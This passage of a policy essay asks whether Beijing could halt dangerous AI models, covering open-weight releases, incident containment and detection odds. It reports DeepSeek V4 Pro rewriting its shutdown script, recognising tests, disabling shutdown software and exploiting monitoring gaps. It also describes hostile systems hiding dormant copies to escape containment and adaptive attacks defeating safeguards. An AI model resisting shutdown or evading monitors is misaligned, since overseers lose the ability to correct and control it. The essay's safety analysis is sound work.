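A halt after open release can still stop the next, stronger version, but blocking one company's model may not gain much time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks, in June 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 went online in July, and UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. Moonshot then released the weights. If Beijing had blocked only GLM-5.2, a stronger open model would still have arrived within about two months. A block has to cover every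 lab to help much, which a state can arrange but a single careful company cannot.

### When a dangerous model gives no warning

The table also applies only if somebody has seen a reason to stop. If a model behaves well in tests but badly in use, people will see no reason, or see one too late.

Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is dangerous. Without guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script 40% of the time. Concordia also found that the model often seemed to know it was being tested, including on a standard benchmark for resistance to shutdown, and advised caution about these results. The true rate could be higher, or it could be lower if the model treated the scenario as a game. This uncertainty would give an official who wanted to dismiss the result a respectable reason to do so, whether it was 40% or zero.

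Warning systems based on past incidents have a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a five-level scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 a consistent pattern of them, and level 4 widespread incidents, measurable harm or evidence of strategic concealment. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. If a model hid its behaviour well, officials might see nothing at levels 2 and 3, when a halt would be least disruptive.

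A late halt is also harder to finish. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which cuts the system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs, and neutralising the threat, which removes whatever is left. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on many devices and start again when officials restore the network. If officials lifted containment too early, they would have to start over, but keeping it in place does more harm every hour. For the most severe class of incident, Gruetzemacher envisages shutting down power infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. No company could do that, so the response would depend entirely on state power.

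Other incidents could happen too fast for any official to stop. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many AI agents competing for resources and exhausting a power or financial system before people can react. For such cases, the paper recommends installing automatic circuit breakers in advance, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange.

The risk that a model could evade a halt mostly concerns future models. Concordia found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had only a limited ability to replicate itself or act covertly over long periods, so cutting off its servers would probably still stop any copy that DeepSeek runs.

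### What officials could order overnight

Some of the tasks that make up company safety work need little more than obedience. Within a day, a government could probably get a lab to:

- stop a public service, and bar its own staff from using the model;
- end a training run, or have the data centre cut off the computing power;
- guard the weights, by disconnecting the machines that store them and limiting who can enter the building;
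- hold back a release.

Guarding the weights is the least certain of these, because it doesn't reveal whether someone has already copied them. The weights are also much easier to guard if the model is switched off. A lab that keeps serving customers has to protect a system that thousands of outsiders are using, which takes serious engineering.

The other tasks take longer. A reliable test for dangerous capabilities needs skilled testers and results from earlier models for comparison, though an emergency team could get a rough answer within days by borrowing an existing set of questions. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of these tests as immature everywhere, and in 2025 they judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Officials could set a danger threshold quickly, but without good tests they wouldn't know whether the model had crossed it.

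Alignment training probably takes months. The best evidence from China is Concordia's comparison of two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, labelled 0424 and 0813. If the labels are dates, less than four months separate the two. The later version was substantially safer, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to get around its safeguards. According to 刘, Anthropic set aside about two months for better safeguards when it delayed its next training run.

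Filters and monitoring are somewhere in between. DeepSeek's guardrails raised its scores against these attacks by 18 to 47 points, and a government could order one company to share its filters with another. The second company would still have to adjust them to its own model, and the staff who review suspicious requests would need some experience recognizing misuse.

Before training a model, developers can remove dangerous material, such as detailed knowledge about pathogens, from the training data. This seems to hold up better against tampering than safety training does, because the model never acquires the knowledge. TC260's Framework 2.0 already recommends leaving out sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Beijing could make that compulsory immediately, but the order would only help with future models, because developers would have to retrain a finished model from the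 start to apply it.

### What the state gains by seizing a lab

A seizure would give the state the weights, the computers and whatever the staff know about the model's dangers. That knowledge varies a lot from lab to lab. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. Officials who took over DeepSeek would therefore find some test records and people who could explain them.

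At a lab that had never run such tests, the new managers could switch the model off or keep running it without knowing what it might do. The engineers could help outside testers work faster, since they know how they built the model and what data it learned from, but they couldn't hand over methods they didn't have. Some of the methods needed for loss of control may not exist anywhere. Somani and colleagues think containing such an event requires advances in technical AI safety.

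A seizure could still keep a dangerous model switched off until someone learns how to test it, but only as long as the new managers resist using it.

### The odds of the whole chain

Some invented numbers show where more state power would matter. Suppose a dangerous model is still inside a lab, and there is a 40% chance that someone detects the danger, a 70% chance that the news then reaches the leaders, a 60% chance that they decide on a halt and a 90% chance that the halt comes in time. The last figure is high because of Beijing's strength. Multiplying the four gives about a 15% chance that the state averts the disaster.

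| What changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Every halt comes in time | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.17 |
| Detection doubles | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.30 |
| A second detector, whose news also goes through the lab | 0.64 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.24 |
| A second detector that tells the leaders directly | 0.568 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.31 |

Perfect stopping power adds very little because the state was already assumed to be good at stopping. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen. If a halt worked only 30% of the time, a stronger state would make a big difference. But people who make the substitution claim usually assume that Beijing can stop almost anything, and if they are right, little is left to gain at that step. If the lab has already published the weights, the 0.9 chance that a halt works falls to about zero, and so does the whole product.

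A second detector with the same 0.4 chance of noticing the danger raises the chance of detection to 0.64 (1 − 0.6²) if the two are independent. It helps more if it can warn the leaders without relying on the lab. The lab's warning has a 0.28 chance of reaching the leaders (0.4 × 0.7) and the second detector's has a 0.4 chance, so the chance that at least one reaches them is 0.568.

The steps are correlated, because an obvious danger is easier to detect, harder to hide from superiors and more likely to frighten the leaders. Suppose half of all dangers are obvious, with chances of 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 at the four steps, and half are subtle, with chances of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.85. Each step has the same average as before, but the overall chance of averting disaster rises to about 0.28, so multiplying the averages can be too pessimistic. However, the state would avert about 54% of the obvious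 disasters and only about 1% of the subtle ones.

Correlation can also work against the state. If the threats that make every halt succeed also frighten managers into silence and reporting falls from 0.7 to 0.6 as a result, the total is 0.14, slightly worse than at the start.

Detectors may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that combining several methods for making AI safe helps only to the extent that they fail in different situations. Likewise, if a model recognises a benchmark, having a second tester run the same benchmark adds little protection.

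More than one outside group has tested DeepSeek's models. In October 2026, a month before Concordia published its assessment, another Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Similar findings from two groups are harder to dismiss than findings from one. But both groups tested a model that was already public, and a lab's internal models don't get this kind of outside testing.

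### A gate before the irreversible step

The best counterargument is that Beijing doesn't have to identify the dangerous model if it restricts every powerful one. Officials could let developers offer new models online but make them wait, say, three months before publishing the weights. This rule wouldn't require early warning from the lab and would apply to every developer at once. Companies could adapt fairly easily, since DeepSeek's new policy already requires separate approval for public download, and developers now have to register their open releases with the commerce ministry.

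The British and American institutes released their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. They found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. With a three-month wait, testers could have examined more than K3's hacking skills, and officials would have had time to read the results.

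Beijing has not used its power this way so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasons that since the government could have stopped the release of the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it must not have considered the risk unacceptable. That may be right, as K3 was still well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, but it is also possible that nobody with authority considered whether the risk was acceptable. Waiting would also have drawbacks. Webster points out that open releases bring Chinese startups attention from investors and talent, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve all their users while training the next model.

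A gate does nothing about danger inside the lab, so the reply needs a further step. Beijing could halt the project and reassign its chips and engineers, along with experts from rival labs, to testing the model and making it safer. The halt would give them time to do the work that the lab had neglected. This is probably the most convincing version of the substitution claim, because the state can move people and computers between companies, which no safety team can do. It only works if the danger is discovered before the model gets out and leaders keep the halt in place for the months that the work takes. Chatham House, a think tank in London, makes a related point about international responses, warning that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. Most of the people doing the work would also be company engineers, so the state would be ordering company safety work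 late.

Several developments would make this reply more convincing:

- Regulators hold back a model's weights because of what the model can do, and not because of what it says about politics.
- The time between online launch and the release of weights grows at several labs at once.
- Officials run a drill in which a lab has to end a training run, and inspectors confirm from the data centre's records how long it took.
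- A lab with a poor safety record gets a government order to improve, and within a few months outside testers find its model clearly safer.

DeepSeek's progress between the two versions of V4 Pro comes closest to the last of these, but nothing in Concordia's account suggests that the state ordered it.
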